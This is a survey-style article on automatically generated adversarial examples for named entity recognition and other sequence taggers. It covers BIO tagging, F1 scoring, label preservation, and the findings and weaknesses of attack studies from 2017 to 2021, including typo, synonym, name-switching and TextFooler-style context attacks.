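# Automatically generated adversarial examples for named entity recognition and other sequence labelling systems

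## What a sequence labelling system does and what counts as an adversarial example for it

Sequence labelling is a natural language processing task in which a program tags every word in a text. Its best-known form, named entity recognition (NER), marks the names of people, organisations and places. Information retrieval, machine translation and question answering all use its output. An adversarial example is a text altered slightly to make the program tag words wrongly, although a human reader would still know the right tags. Since the late 2010s, researchers have written software that makes these alterations automatically, both to find weaknesses in the programs and to produce extra training material.

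### Tags and taggers

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, define sequence labelling as taking a sequence of words and returning a sequence of labels of the same length. Any system that does this is a tagger. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word with its grammatical class, so "book" is a verb in "book that flight" and a noun in "hand me that book". Chunking groups words into short phrases. Slot filling picks out the details that a voice assistant needs from a request, such as the destination and date of a flight.

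Part-of-speech taggers for English label about 97% of words correctly, roughly the same as people. A program that gives every word its most frequent tag gets about 92%. NER is harder because the tagger has to find where each name begins and ends, and the same name can belong to several types. "Washington" may be a president, a sports team, a city or a government, and often only the surrounding words show which.

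Most systems use BIO tags to represent names of several words with one tag per word. The first word of an entity gets a tag beginning with B, each later word in it gets a tag beginning with I, and every word outside an entity gets the tag O. The B and I tags also include the entity type, so B-PER marks the first word of a person's name. A system with n entity types has 2n + 1 tags, so four types require nine tags.

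Take the sentence "Maria Silva joined Acme in Lisbon" and a tagger that misses the surname:

| Word | Correct tag | Tagger's output |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | B-PER | B-PER |
| Silva | I-PER | O |
| joined | O | O |
| Acme | B-ORG | B-ORG |
| in | O | O |
| Lisbon | B-LOC | B-LOC |

Five of the six tags are right, an accuracy of 83%. The usual score for NER, entity-level F1, is stricter. In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003) count an entity as correct only if it matches the annotated one exactly. The tagger returned three entities ("Maria", "Acme", "Lisbon"), of which two are correct, so its precision P is 2/3. The sentence contains three entities, of which the tagger found two, so its recall R is also 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which here is 2/3.

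If the tagger had missed "Maria Silva" altogether, only four of the six tags would be right, but precision would rise to 2/2 and F1 to 0.8. A partly found name counts as two errors, a false entity and a missing one. Jurafsky and Martin point out this oddity and its cause, which is that developers train taggers on words but evaluate them on entities. An attacker who wants to lower F1 therefore does more damage by making the tagger find only part of a name than by making it miss the whole name.

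Most of the taggers in this literature are built on BERT, a masked language model that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting a hidden word in the middle of a text from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). For each word of a sentence, the trained model produces a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and everything around it. A small final layer, trained on annotated text, converts this vector into one score per tag, and the tagger picks the tag with the highest score. Because every vector depends on the whole sentence, changing one word can alter the tag of any other.

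In this simple design the tagger chooses each tag separately, and nothing stops it from putting an I-PER straight after an O. The lecture slides *Deep Learning Applications in Natural Language Processing* give this as the reason for adding a conditional random field (CRF), a final layer that scores whole tag sequences. In its common linear-chain form the score of a sequence Y for a sentence X is a sum over the words:

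score(X, Y) = Σᵢ [ e(yᵢ, X, i) + t(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ) ]

Here e measures how well tag yᵢ suits word i, and t measures how well yᵢ follows the tag before it. The probability of Y is exp(score(X, Y)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all possible sequences. For six words and nine tags, there are 9⁶, or 531,441, possible sequences. Because each term involves at most a tag and the one before it, the Viterbi algorithm can find the highest-scoring sequence without listing them all. A CRF makes the output more consistent, but because it links neighbouring tags, an error on one word can cause an error on the next.

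### Three datasets, and why missed names matter

Experiments on attacks reuse the same few collections of annotated text. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder describe CoNLL-2003, whose English part consists of Reuters news stories from 1996 and has four entity types: persons, locations, organisations and miscellaneous names. According to *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2023), OntoNotes 5.0 covers English, Chinese and Arabic and has eighteen types, seven of which are values such as dates and percentages. W-NUT 2017 consists of social media text with six types, and its organisers chose the texts for rare and newly emerging names.

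W-NUT 2017 shows how much a good score can depend on familiar names. Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*, excluded from the development and test data every text that contained an entity from the training data. The best of seven systems reached an F1 of 41.86, whereas the best system on English CoNLL-2003 had reached 88.76 fourteen years earlier. The comparison is rough, because the W-NUT systems also had to cope with noisy spelling and a training set of only 1,000 tweets. But unfamiliar names do seem to have caused errors. Some systems tagged only "Andrew" in "Andrew Little", and many had trouble with names from other languages, such as "Zlatan".

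Errors of this kind matter most where no one checks the output. If a hospital uses a tagger to black out patients' names before releasing its records, any surname the tagger misses stays legible. A tagger with a high average F1 can still expose patients with unusual names in this way.

### Adversarial examples and label preservation

*SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021) defines an adversarial attack as a process that makes small changes to an input the model handles correctly to produce one that it gets wrong. Let f be the tagger, x a sentence and y its correct tags. An attack starts with f(x) = y, at least for the entity under attack, and looks for a slightly changed sentence x′, with correct tags y′, such that f(x′) ≠ y′.

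We can tell whether a tagger has erred on an altered sentence only if we know the sentence's correct tags, y′. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) uses the term label preservation for keeping the original correct label. In its setting, the altered review must change a program's output from positive to negative, or the reverse, while a human reader still finds the same sentiment in it. For a tagger, label preservation means that the correct tag of every word in the altered text is known, normally because the alteration leaves the tags unchanged.

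There are two main ways to do this. A context attack changes only words outside the entities. For example, "Maria Silva left Acme in Lisbon" has the same tags as the original. An entity attack changes the entities themselves, usually to others of the same type. "Maria Silva joined Norsk Hydro in Lisbon" needs one more tag than the original, and the attacker knows which tag because the new name came from a list of organisations.

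A change to a sentence can preserve its labels even if it makes the sentence false or alters its meaning. In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) discuss replacing "Japan" with "China" in the sentence "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". The new sentence is false, but its last word is still the name of a country, and a tagger should still label it as one. They add that real texts also contain false statements.

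### Why attacks on classifiers do not carry over

By 2021 there were many attacks on text classifiers, programs that give a whole text one label. Simoncini and Spanakis found that the two most popular toolkits for running them, TextAttack and OpenAttack, did not support taggers. Part of the difficulty is that the attacker of a tagger has to decide what to aim at before the search can begin. An attack on a classifier tries to lower the model's confidence in the correct label, but a tagger produces a separate set of scores for every word. A sentence may hold several entities, each of which may depend on different context words. An entity may also span several words, so an attack can succeed on one part of a name and fail on the rest.

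The other, more fundamental obstacle is that changing one word can change the correct output. Replacing one word in a long film review almost never changes whether the review is positive or negative, but Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, observe that this stability disappears when the output is a structure over the words. In their example from dependency parsing, which works out the grammatical links between words, "I am a writer" and "I fire a writer" differ in a single word and have different parses. The attacker does not know the new correct parse, so a method that searches step by step has no correct answer against which to judge its next step.

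The same thing happens with names. Inserting one word to get "Maria Silva joined Acme Bank in Lisbon" makes the organisation two words long. Replacing "joined" with "married" instead makes "Acme" more plausibly a person, even though that word hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues call such cases label shift. In one of their examples, an attack changed "Ceremony for the 2000 Sydney Paralympics" to "Tournament for the 2000 soccer Paralympics". The original tags mark a place name where "soccer" now stands, so a tagger that finds no place name there is right, but an automatic count would still record the attack as a success. Researchers disagree about how many published successes are of this kind.

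Attackers can reduce the risk by restricting which changes they allow, though each restriction leaves the attack fewer sentences to try. Dirkson and colleagues allow only synonyms with the same part of speech and, in a context attack, leave all entities in the sentence unchanged. In two of their word-level attacks, Simoncini and Spanakis reject any replacement that is itself a name. None of these rules would be certain to catch "married".

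### What the attacker sees

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which small changes to the word vectors would make the correct tags less likely. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, but the term covers two different situations. Simoncini and Spanakis use it for attackers who see the model's confidence scores. Dirkson and colleagues also call their method black-box because it needs no knowledge of the architecture or training data, although it uses the raw score of every tag. With scores, an attacker can see when a failed replacement has brought the tagger closer to a mistake, and can build on that replacement.

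An attacker who sees only the final tags lacks this guidance, because a change either flips a tag or appears to do nothing. An attack that depends on scores cannot run against a service that returns only tagged text. The method of Yang and colleagues needs only the tags. It tries inserting one word at many positions and compares the tags before and after. The number of attempts also matters, and Simoncini and Spanakis capped their main attacks at 512 calls to the model per sentence.

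### How researchers measure an attack

The headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of targets that the attack makes the system get wrong. Researchers choose different targets, and different thresholds for "wrong":

| Work | Targets | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Dirkson and colleagues | Entities that the tagger had right before the attack | The whole entity is wrong; a separate partial rate covers entities that are at least half wrong |
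| Simoncini and Spanakis | Sentences | At least one entity is wrong |
| Yang and colleagues | Sentences, with a separate rate for entities | An inserted word disturbs tags elsewhere, or its own tag changes when an unrelated entity disappears |
| Han and colleagues | Words and sentences, reported separately | The output differs from that of other models for the same task |

Success rates are higher when counted by sentence than by entity, because one wrong entity is enough to make the whole sentence count as an error. If an attack succeeds on each entity independently with probability 0.3, a sentence with three entities contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. Sentence rates also need a baseline, because models make errors on unaltered text. When Han and colleagues ran their target parser on unaltered text, treating the parses on which two other parsers agreed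 as correct, it erred on 4.6% of the words but 40.7% of the sentences. An attack that fools half the sentences in that setting adds little to the parser's existing error rate.

The partial rate of Dirkson and colleagues also differs from exact-match scoring in how it treats incomplete entities. In their example, a tagger marks "Republic of China" correctly until "bought" is replaced with "purchased", and then marks only "China". They count this as a partial success, whereas the exact-match rule counts the whole entity as missed.

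Measuring the fall in F1 between the original and the altered texts avoids some of these choices. It also takes into account spurious entities, which the tagger predicts where none exist, because they lower precision. The search in *SeqAttack* does not reward spurious entities. Simoncini and Spanakis justify this by saying that the CoNLL-2003 metrics consider only the annotated entities, but that does not fit the CoNLL-2003 definition of precision as the share of entities found that are correct.

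Two more measures describe how much an attack changes a sentence. The first is the percentage of words changed. Simoncini and Spanakis calculate it over all the words in a sentence, while Dirkson and colleagues count only words outside entities, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The second is sentence similarity. A separate model, often the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the original and altered sentences into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Dirkson and colleagues discard any candidate that scores below 0.8. Such a threshold filters out replacements that badly distort the sentence, but it doesn't ensure that the original tags are still correct. For example, adding "Bank" after "Acme" barely changes what the sentence is about but makes the old tags wrong.

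## The first attacks on taggers, 2017 to 2020: altered word vectors, misspellings and learned sentence generators

*Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev, 2017) made small changes to the numbers a part-of-speech tagger uses to represent words. This early work on adversarial examples for taggers did not alter any text. Attacks on the text itself followed in 2020.

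### Worst-case changes to word vectors

Yasunaga and colleagues used a BiLSTM-CRF, a common tagger design before BERT. It looks up a stored vector for each word, combines it with a second vector computed from the word's letters, processes the sentence in both directions and uses a CRF to choose the tag sequence. Training lowers a loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability the tagger assigns to the correct tags.

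Let s be all the word and letter vectors of a sentence joined into one long vector, y the correct tags and θ the tagger's current parameters. The worst-case perturbation η is the change of length at most ε that raises the loss most:

η = argmax L(θ; s + η′, y), over all η′ with ‖η′‖ ≤ ε

No one can compute this exactly for a deep network, so Yasunaga and colleagues treat the loss as a straight-line function near s. Such a function rises fastest along its gradient, which gives

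η ≈ ε g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ L(θ; s, y)

They then train on the original and the perturbed vectors together, with the same correct tags for both:

L̃ = γ L(θ; s, y) + (1 − γ) L(θ; s + η, y), with γ = 0.5

The procedure computes a new η at every training step because the tagger's weak points change with its parameters. It also rescales the vectors to a fixed spread so that the network can't make the perturbation negligible by learning very large vectors. The limit ε is α√D, where D is the number of entries in s. α was 0.01 for the main English dataset and 0.05 for nearly all the others.

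This method, embedding-space adversarial training, made taggers slightly more accurate. On newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, accuracy rose from 97.54% to 97.58%, or about 50 more correct words in a test set of 130,000. Accuracy also rose in all 27 languages of a second collection, by about 0.25 percentage points on average, with larger gains where training text was scarce. F1 for NER on CoNLL-2003 rose from 91.22 to 91.56. Yasunaga and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, in which the perturbed vectors keep the tagger from fitting its training sentences too closely. In Romanian, the ordinary tagger's loss on held-out text began to rise after 1,000 training iterations, while the adversarially trained tagger's loss kept falling until 2,500.

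All of these scores come from unaltered text, so they do not show whether the tagger would withstand altered text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), who introduced the method in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, proposed it purely as regularisation. They no longer intended it as a defence, because a perturbed vector corresponds to no actual word and an attacker can only type words.

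The perturbations are also far smaller than the change from replacing a word. In a 25-word sentence with α = 0.01, the whole perturbation, excluding the letter vectors, is 5% as long as a typical word vector (0.01 × √25). Replacing a word with an unrelated one moves its vector by more than the vector's own length. A synonym's vector is closer, but probably still more than 5% of that length away.

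The closest evidence on altered text is how the tagger handled words it had never seen in training. In English, accuracy on these words fell slightly, from 92.25% to 92.01%, while accuracy on the words next to them rose from 97.76% to 98.06%. The rise would matter for context attacks, which often put an unusual word beside a familiar one, but the two changes amount to only about 8 and 19 words respectively.

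A direct test came later, on sentiment classification rather than tagging. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on film reviews with a version of the method that takes three gradient steps instead of one. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 93.49% to 93.80%, but the model became easier to fool with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near neighbours. TextFooler succeeded on 94.7% of the reviews, up from 80.6% for ordinary BERT. The method helped against two of the other three attacks, whose success rates fell from 59.5% to 43.0% and from 68.8% to 61.0%, but the average success rate over all four rose slightly.

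### Misspellings and synonyms in medical text

Typing errors are a simple way to alter a real text without changing its tags. *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks* (Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues, 2020) tried them on BERT taggers that label chemicals and diseases. The test text came from BC5CDR, a set of 1,500 PubMed articles with 4,409 annotated chemicals and 5,818 diseases.

The attack uses a separate program to find the medical words in each sentence, then alters them by a fixed rule, regardless of how the tagger responds. One rule swaps two neighbouring letters, which turns "warfarin" into "warafrin". Another replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, giving "warfsrin". A synonym rule, applied only to chemicals and diseases, substitutes the closest related term in UMLS, a large medical vocabulary, so "warfarin" becomes "potassium warfarin".

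F1 fell sharply for a BERT model pre-trained on PubMed abstracts:

| Test text | Chemicals | Diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.901 | 0.838 |
| Letter swaps | 0.708 | 0.441 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.583 | 0.368 |
| Synonyms | 0.739 | 0.362 |

The 2020 paper prints the two typo figures in the first column in the opposite order. The order here follows *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, the 2021 follow-up by Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues, which agrees with the 2020 paper on every other figure for this model. The order affects the 2020 paper's conclusion that a second BERT model, additionally pre-trained on hospital records, was much weaker against keyboard typos on chemicals. In the 2021 order, the two models are half a point apart.

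These tests are harsher than anything a tagger would encounter in a published article. Letter swaps garble six of the twelve words in the example sentence, and the follow-up reports that about a third of the words in the whole text were altered. In the disease test, synonyms changed only about 10% of the words but hurt performance as much as the typos did. Araujo and colleagues suggest that disease synonyms tend to be longer than the originals and look nothing like them. For example, "arrhythmia" became "heart conduction disorder", whereas "morphine" became "morphine sulfate".

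How a model represents words seems to explain much of the damage from typos. In the 2021 tests, keyboard typos lowered the score on chemicals from 0.873 to 0.231 for a tagger with one stored vector per word, as expected when most misspelled words have no stored vector. The best BERT model, which breaks unfamiliar words into shorter known pieces, fell from 0.937 to 0.745. BioELMo, which builds its vectors from letters, lost the least, falling from 0.923 to 0.838.

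Synonyms again raise the problem of label preservation, because "morphine sulfate" needs one more tag than "morphine". In 2021 Araujo and colleagues adjusted the correct tags when this happened. The 2020 paper mentions no adjustment, but its synonym scores for this model are identical to the later ones, so both probably used the same corrected text. It is less clear whether each substitute was suitable. *BBAEG* (2021), which describes an attack on medical text classifiers, points out that most biomedical entities are phrases, such as "colorectal adenoma", and that a program has to match the whole phrase to a vocabulary entry to find a correct synonym.

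When Araujo and colleagues added altered copies of the training text and retrained, F1 on disease synonyms rose from 0.362 to 0.814, and training on typos also recovered much of the loss on diseases. But the synonym rule always looks up terms in the same vocabulary, so a disease that occurs in both the training and the test text would normally get the same new name in both. The tagger may only have learned these substitutes.

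### A generator that learns to produce errors

When a fixed rule changes a sentence, the effect on the tags is easy to work out. Han and colleagues wanted to rewrite whole sentences, so they no longer knew the correct tags. Their attack uses a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that takes in one sentence and produces another, possibly of a different length. They applied it to part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing.

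The generator first learns to reproduce Penn Treebank sentences in which some words are hidden, so that at the start it does little more than copy. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to depart from the original. It produces a new sentence, and three taggers of different designs tag it: the victim A and two reference taggers, B and C. The sentence receives the score

s_p = −f(A, B) − f(A, C) + f(B, C)

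where f measures how far two outputs agree. (Han and colleagues describe f as measuring difference, but the signs make sense only if it measures agreement.) The score is highest when B and C agree with each other and disagree with A. In that case the method takes the shared output of B and C as the correct answer and A's output as an error.

Without further constraints, the generator could earn this score with gibberish. The full reward therefore has two more terms:

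s = α s_p + β s_f + γ s_m

The fluency term s_f is lower for sentences that have low probability under the language model GPT-2, and s_m compares the meaning of the new sentence with that of the original. For tagging, the weights were α = 1, β = 0.001 and γ = 30. After each round, the training algorithm makes the generator more likely to produce high-scoring sentences. The attack is black-box, using only the victim model's final outputs, and it needs these only during training. Once trained, the generator turns any sentence into an attack in a single pass.

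In one example, "Stocks kept falling." became "But stocks went falling", and the victim tagged "But" as a proper noun. Han and colleagues compared the generator with a simpler attack that moves a word's vector along the gradient, much as Yasunaga and colleagues did, and then substitutes the nearest real word. They also had trained annotators check 50 sentences. The table gives the share of sentences with at least one error:

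| Text | Tagging, by reference models | Tagging, by annotators | Parsing, by reference models | Parsing, by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 45.7% | not reported | 40.7% | not reported |
| Gradient word replacement | 71.6% | 16% | 67.4% | 64% |
| Generated sentences | 89.0% | 52% | 89.0% | 72% |

For tagging, the annotators confirmed far fewer errors than the reference models counted. The two columns cover slightly different sentences, because the automatic count excludes those on which B and C disagree. Even so, a gap of 37 points is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of 50.

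The method depends on B and C rarely making the same mistakes as each other or as A. If all three taggers make the same error in a new sentence, A's output matches both references, so the sentence scores low and the generator learns to avoid it, even though it is a genuine adversarial example. The attack therefore cannot find errors that all three taggers share, and its success rate does not count them.

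If B and C make the same error and A, the victim, is right, the sentence still gets the highest possible score, and the method wrongly counts it as a successful attack. This is more likely in generated sentences than in ordinary text, because the generator is trained to raise the reward and can do so by producing strange sentences on which both references fail. These false successes would account for at least part of the gap between 89% and 52%.

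Han and colleagues used parsing to test how the choice of reference models affects the results. When all three parsers had the same design and differed only in their random starting values, the success rate, as judged by annotators, fell from 72% to 64% of sentences and from 18.3% to 11.4% of words. When only the two references shared a design, the rate was 62% of sentences and 13.6% of words, and the sentences were less fluent. Both results fit the argument, but the drops in the sentence rate amount to only four or five sentences in a sample of 50.

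It is also unclear how many of the errors in the 52% the attack caused. Yasunaga and colleagues' tagger has a similar design and almost the same accuracy, and it made at least one error in 41% of ordinary test sentences when they scored it against the treebank's own tags. The annotators were evidently more lenient, since they found errors in only 16% of the sentences with replaced words. The 52% has no baseline without their judgements of unaltered sentences.

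For adversarial retraining, Han and colleagues added 1,000 generated sentences to the tagger's training data, and accuracy on the ordinary test set rose from 97.55% to 97.68%. They retrained the parser with 2,000 new sentences, treating the parses on which B and C agreed as correct, and the share of words it linked to the right head rose from 95.42% to 95.63%. More than a third of this gain may come simply from having more data, because adding 2,000 ordinary newspaper sentences with parses from the same two models raised the figure to 95.51%.

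These scores are also for clean text. Han and colleagues tested resistance to attack only on the parser, where the attack's success rate, as judged by annotators, fell from 72% to 70% of sentences, a difference of one sentence in 50, and from 18.3% to 17.0% of words. They report a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ for the change in sentences. A plain one-sided sign test on 50 sentences cannot give a value below about 10⁻¹⁵, so their calculation, which used resampling, probably counted repeated copies of the same sentences as new evidence. They report no new attack on the retrained tagger, so their results do not show that retraining made it harder to fool.

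### Names from other countries

An attacker who replaces a name with another of the same type does not need reference models, because the new name's type is known in advance. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) used such replacements to test whether NER systems work equally well on names from different countries. This is more an audit than an attack, since it does not search for the names that cause the most errors. Later work replaced names on a larger scale.

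Agarwal and colleagues collected 20 common first names and 10 common family names for each of the 15 most populous countries, and combined them into 20 full names per country. They replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with one of these names, measured F1, repeated this with the other 19 and averaged the scores. Where the text gave only a surname, they used only the new surname. For the United States they also used a second, deliberately difficult list, with Native American and African American names and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as "Madison" and "Brown".

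They tested two LSTM taggers from 2015 and 2016, one that uses only whole words and one that also uses letters, and a BERT tagger. F1 for persons was as follows:

| Names in the test set | Words only | Words and letters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 96.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| United States, common | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| India | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Ethiopia | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.1 |
| Nigeria | 94.1 | 96.8 | 93.8 |
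| United States, difficult | 90.2 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Indonesia | 88.7 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Vietnam | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.8 |

These scores count single words rather than whole entities, so they run higher than entity-level F1 and cannot be compared with it. BERT had the best score on most lists but the worst of the three systems on names from Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Philippines. Its scores fell almost entirely because it missed names. With Vietnamese names, its precision stayed at 98% but its recall fell from 98.1% to 84.2%, so it missed nearly one in six of the words in people's names.

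Averages over 20 names also hide large differences between individual names. The words-only tagger scored 98.8 on "Jose Mari Andrada" and 37.8 on "Trinity Washington".

In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues replaced persons, places and organisations together, choosing a random replacement for each entity instead of using one name throughout. They sorted the organisations by hand into categories such as airlines, banks and sports teams, and replaced each with another from its category, so that a newspaper would not replace a bank from which someone had withdrawn money. With Vietnamese names, F1 over all entity types fell from 91.2 to 73.6 for the words-only tagger and from 94.4 to 88.2 for BERT.

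The words-only tagger made mistakes even where the correct label was clear from the context. It labelled "Tien Phong" as a person after "the Italian newspaper", and "Ha Long Bay" as a person after "Bottom team". Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such systems probably rely on the word itself and largely ignore the words around it. They considered whether the mismatch between "Italian" and a Vietnamese name might have confused the tagger, but it correctly labelled Indian and Vietnamese names after "German".

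The loss of capital letters may explain some of the errors, along with unfamiliar names. Agarwal and colleagues used a version of BERT that ignores capitals, because it scored better than the version that keeps them. Without capitals, the Vietnamese name "My On" is identical to the English words "my on". This may also explain why BERT's F1 was only 92.3 on the difficult American list, even though words like "Brown" are common in English text.

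## Searching for context words to replace: text-classifier attacks adapted to NER from 2021

The misspelling rules and name lists of 2020 alter a text the same way regardless of how the tagger responds. By then, attacks on text classifiers were measuring how much each word contributed to the classifier's answer and replacing the most influential words first. In 2021, two groups applied this kind of search to NER. Dirkson and colleagues adapted a single attack, and Simoncini and Spanakis built SeqAttack, a toolkit that runs several.

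### A context attack, step by step

Dirkson and colleagues started from TextFooler, the attack presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019). TextFooler deletes each word of a text in turn and measures how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. It then tries synonyms for the words whose deletion lowered the score most. On short film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six.

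The adapted attack produces a separate altered sentence for each entity the tagger labelled correctly. It never changes the entities themselves or stop words such as "the" and "in".

The attack begins by ranking the remaining words. Let X be the sentence, X₋w the sentence without the word w, Y the correct tag of the entity word under attack, and F_T(X) the tagger's raw score for tag T on that entity word. If the tagger still chooses Y without w, the importance of w is the fall in the correct tag's score:

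I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X₋w)

If the tagger switches to a wrong tag Z, the attack adds the rise in that tag's score:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X₋w)] + [F_Z(X₋w) − F_Z(X)]

Suppose the tagger gives "Acme" in "Maria Silva recently joined Acme in Lisbon" a score of 7.0 for B-ORG and 2.0 for B-PER. Deleting "recently" lowers the B-ORG score to 6.5 and leaves the tag unchanged, so the importance of "recently" is 7.0 − 6.5 = 0.5. Deleting "joined" lowers the B-ORG score to 4.0 and raises the B-PER score to 5.0, which changes the tag to B-PER. The importance of "joined" is therefore (7.0 − 4.0) + (5.0 − 2.0) = 6.0, and the attack tries to replace it first. If an entity has several words, the attack calculates a context word's importance for each word of the entity and adds the results.

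A tagger picks the tag with the highest score, so lowering the correct tag's score doesn't bring the tagger closer to an error if the other scores fall just as much. The formula leaves out the other scores when the tag stays the same, so it may rank some words too high or too low.

For the top-ranked word, the attack collects up to 50 synonyms whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.5, using word vectors designed to keep synonyms close together and opposites apart. For example, "obtained" passes as a synonym of "bought", but "forfeited" does not. Dirkson and colleagues describe the 0.5 threshold as stricter than the 0 used in earlier work, but Jin and colleagues report a threshold of 0.7.

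The attack then discards synonyms that have a different part of speech or push the similarity of the whole sentence below 0.8. If any remaining synonym makes the model mislabel the whole entity, the attack takes the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise, among the synonyms that change the most tags in the entity, it picks the one that most lowers the scores of the tags that are still correct. If no synonym lowers them, the original word stays. The attack then moves to the next word in the ranking, and continues until the model mislabels the whole entity or no words are left. Only the similarity threshold limits how many words it may change.

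### How often the context attack succeeded

Dirkson and colleagues trained three BERT taggers per dataset, differing only in their random starting values, and attacked them on about 500 test sentences from each. Besides CoNLL-2003, W-NUT 2017 and BC5CDR, they used the NCBI disease corpus, in which disease is the only entity type. The table gives averages over the three taggers:

| Dataset | Entities fully wrong | Entities partly wrong | Context words changed |
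|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 36.3% | 51.0% | 15.6% |
| W-NUT 2017 | 42.2% | 51.6% | 13.2% |
| BC5CDR | 38.8% | 45.9% | 12.3% |
| NCBI disease | 20.2% | 29.3% | 12.4% |

Replacing a single word was enough in over 75% of cases on CoNLL-2003 and W-NUT 2017. Rare synonyms, such as "salubrious" for "healthy", worked well. The taggers missed about half of the CoNLL-2003 entities they got fully wrong and gave the others the wrong type.

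Dirkson and colleagues report that the attack fooled BERT on 87.3% of CoNLL-2003 entities, which is the sum of the full rate (36.3%) and the partial rate (51.0%). The partial rate seems too high to be a share of all entities, because a one-word entity cannot be partly wrong and most names in CoNLL-2003 are single words. It may be a share of the longer names only, in which case the two rates cannot be added, or it may count the pieces into which BERT splits unfamiliar words. The full rate does not have this problem and is the safer figure to use.

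It is also much lower than TextFooler's success rate on film reviews, which works out at 87% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. This difference is to be expected if the name itself is strong evidence of its type. TextFooler can replace the words that express a reviewer's opinion, but a context attack cannot replace a name such as "Lisbon". When Dirkson and colleagues replaced the names instead, the attack almost always succeeded.

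Most of the decisive words were within two words of the entity, and many were verbs. Distant words sometimes mattered too, especially in lists. For example, one sentence lists the nationalities of a group of nuns and priests, and the form of the list helps to show what kind of name comes next. Sentences that were longer or had more replaceable words were easier to attack, probably because they gave the search more substitutions to try.

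Dirkson and colleagues tested whether the ranking matters by running the attack again on CoNLL-2003 with and without it. The attack made 37.3% of entities fully wrong with ranking, which is close to the main result, but only 9.5% without it.

The size of this gap is surprising, because ranking only determines the order in which the attack tries the words, and both versions can try them all. A useless early replacement could use up part of the permitted change to the sentence and so rule out better replacements later. But the altered sentences in the version without ranking had a similarity of 0.983 to the originals, far above the minimum of 0.8, so few failed attacks can have used up the permitted change, unless that figure excludes them. The version without ranking may therefore have differed in some other way as well.

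### BERT models for medical text

Dirkson and colleagues also attacked two BERT models made for scientific text, BioBERT and SciBERT. BioBERT is the original BERT trained further on biomedical articles, and it keeps BERT's word-piece vocabulary. SciBERT was trained from scratch with a scientific vocabulary.

Specialised training did not protect BioBERT or SciBERT. BioBERT's results were within about one percentage point of ordinary BERT's on both medical datasets. SciBERT did worse than BERT, getting 45.0% of BC5CDR entities fully wrong against 38.8%, and 26.4% of NCBI diseases against 20.2%. Dirkson and colleagues suggest that SciBERT's vocabulary makes it more sensitive when a common English word replaces a technical one. That is plausible, but SciBERT also differs from BERT in its training text, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

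### What human readers thought of the sentences

Four doctoral students with a background in linguistics rated the grammar of original and altered sentences on a five-point scale. Two of them worked on CoNLL-2003 and two on BC5CDR. All four gave lower marks after the context attack:

| Annotator | Original sentences | After the context attack |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, first | 3.51 | 3.05 |
| CoNLL-2003, second | 4.34 | 3.68 |
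| BC5CDR, first | 4.43 | 3.86 |
| BC5CDR, second | 4.78 | 4.35 |

The average ratings stayed above 3 ("acceptable"), but the raters agreed only moderately. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.353 for CoNLL-2003 and 0.177 for BC5CDR. Dirkson and colleagues attribute the lower figure to lay readers' difficulty with medical sentences.

They read the examples themselves and found several kinds of faulty synonym. "Surfed the Internet" could become "paddled the Internet", because the word vectors do not depend on a word's sense in the sentence. In "to vie for top UN post", "existence" replaced "vie", which is also the French word for life. The part-of-speech filter let "open" become "openness", and some replacements broke number agreement, as in "one dossiers".

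Although these sentences are nonsensical, the correct tags for the names in them are probably unchanged. But the raters judged only grammar and nobody checked the tags, so some of the 36.3% may be cases where the new context changed the correct tags.

### SeqAttack's components and goal function

SeqAttack extends TextAttack, a toolkit for attacks on classifiers. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) built TextAttack from four components, so that researchers can replace one without rewriting the others. A transformation generates altered versions of the text, for example by replacing a word. Constraints exclude versions that differ too much from the original. A goal function scores how close each remaining version is to fooling the model, and a search method selects which versions to try next.

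For a classifier, the goal function is simply 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct label. For a tagger, Simoncini and Spanakis average over all m words that belong to entities:

score(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ gᵢ

If the tagger labels entity word i correctly with confidence pᵢ, then gᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. If it mislabels the word, gᵢ = 1. Words outside the entities add nothing.

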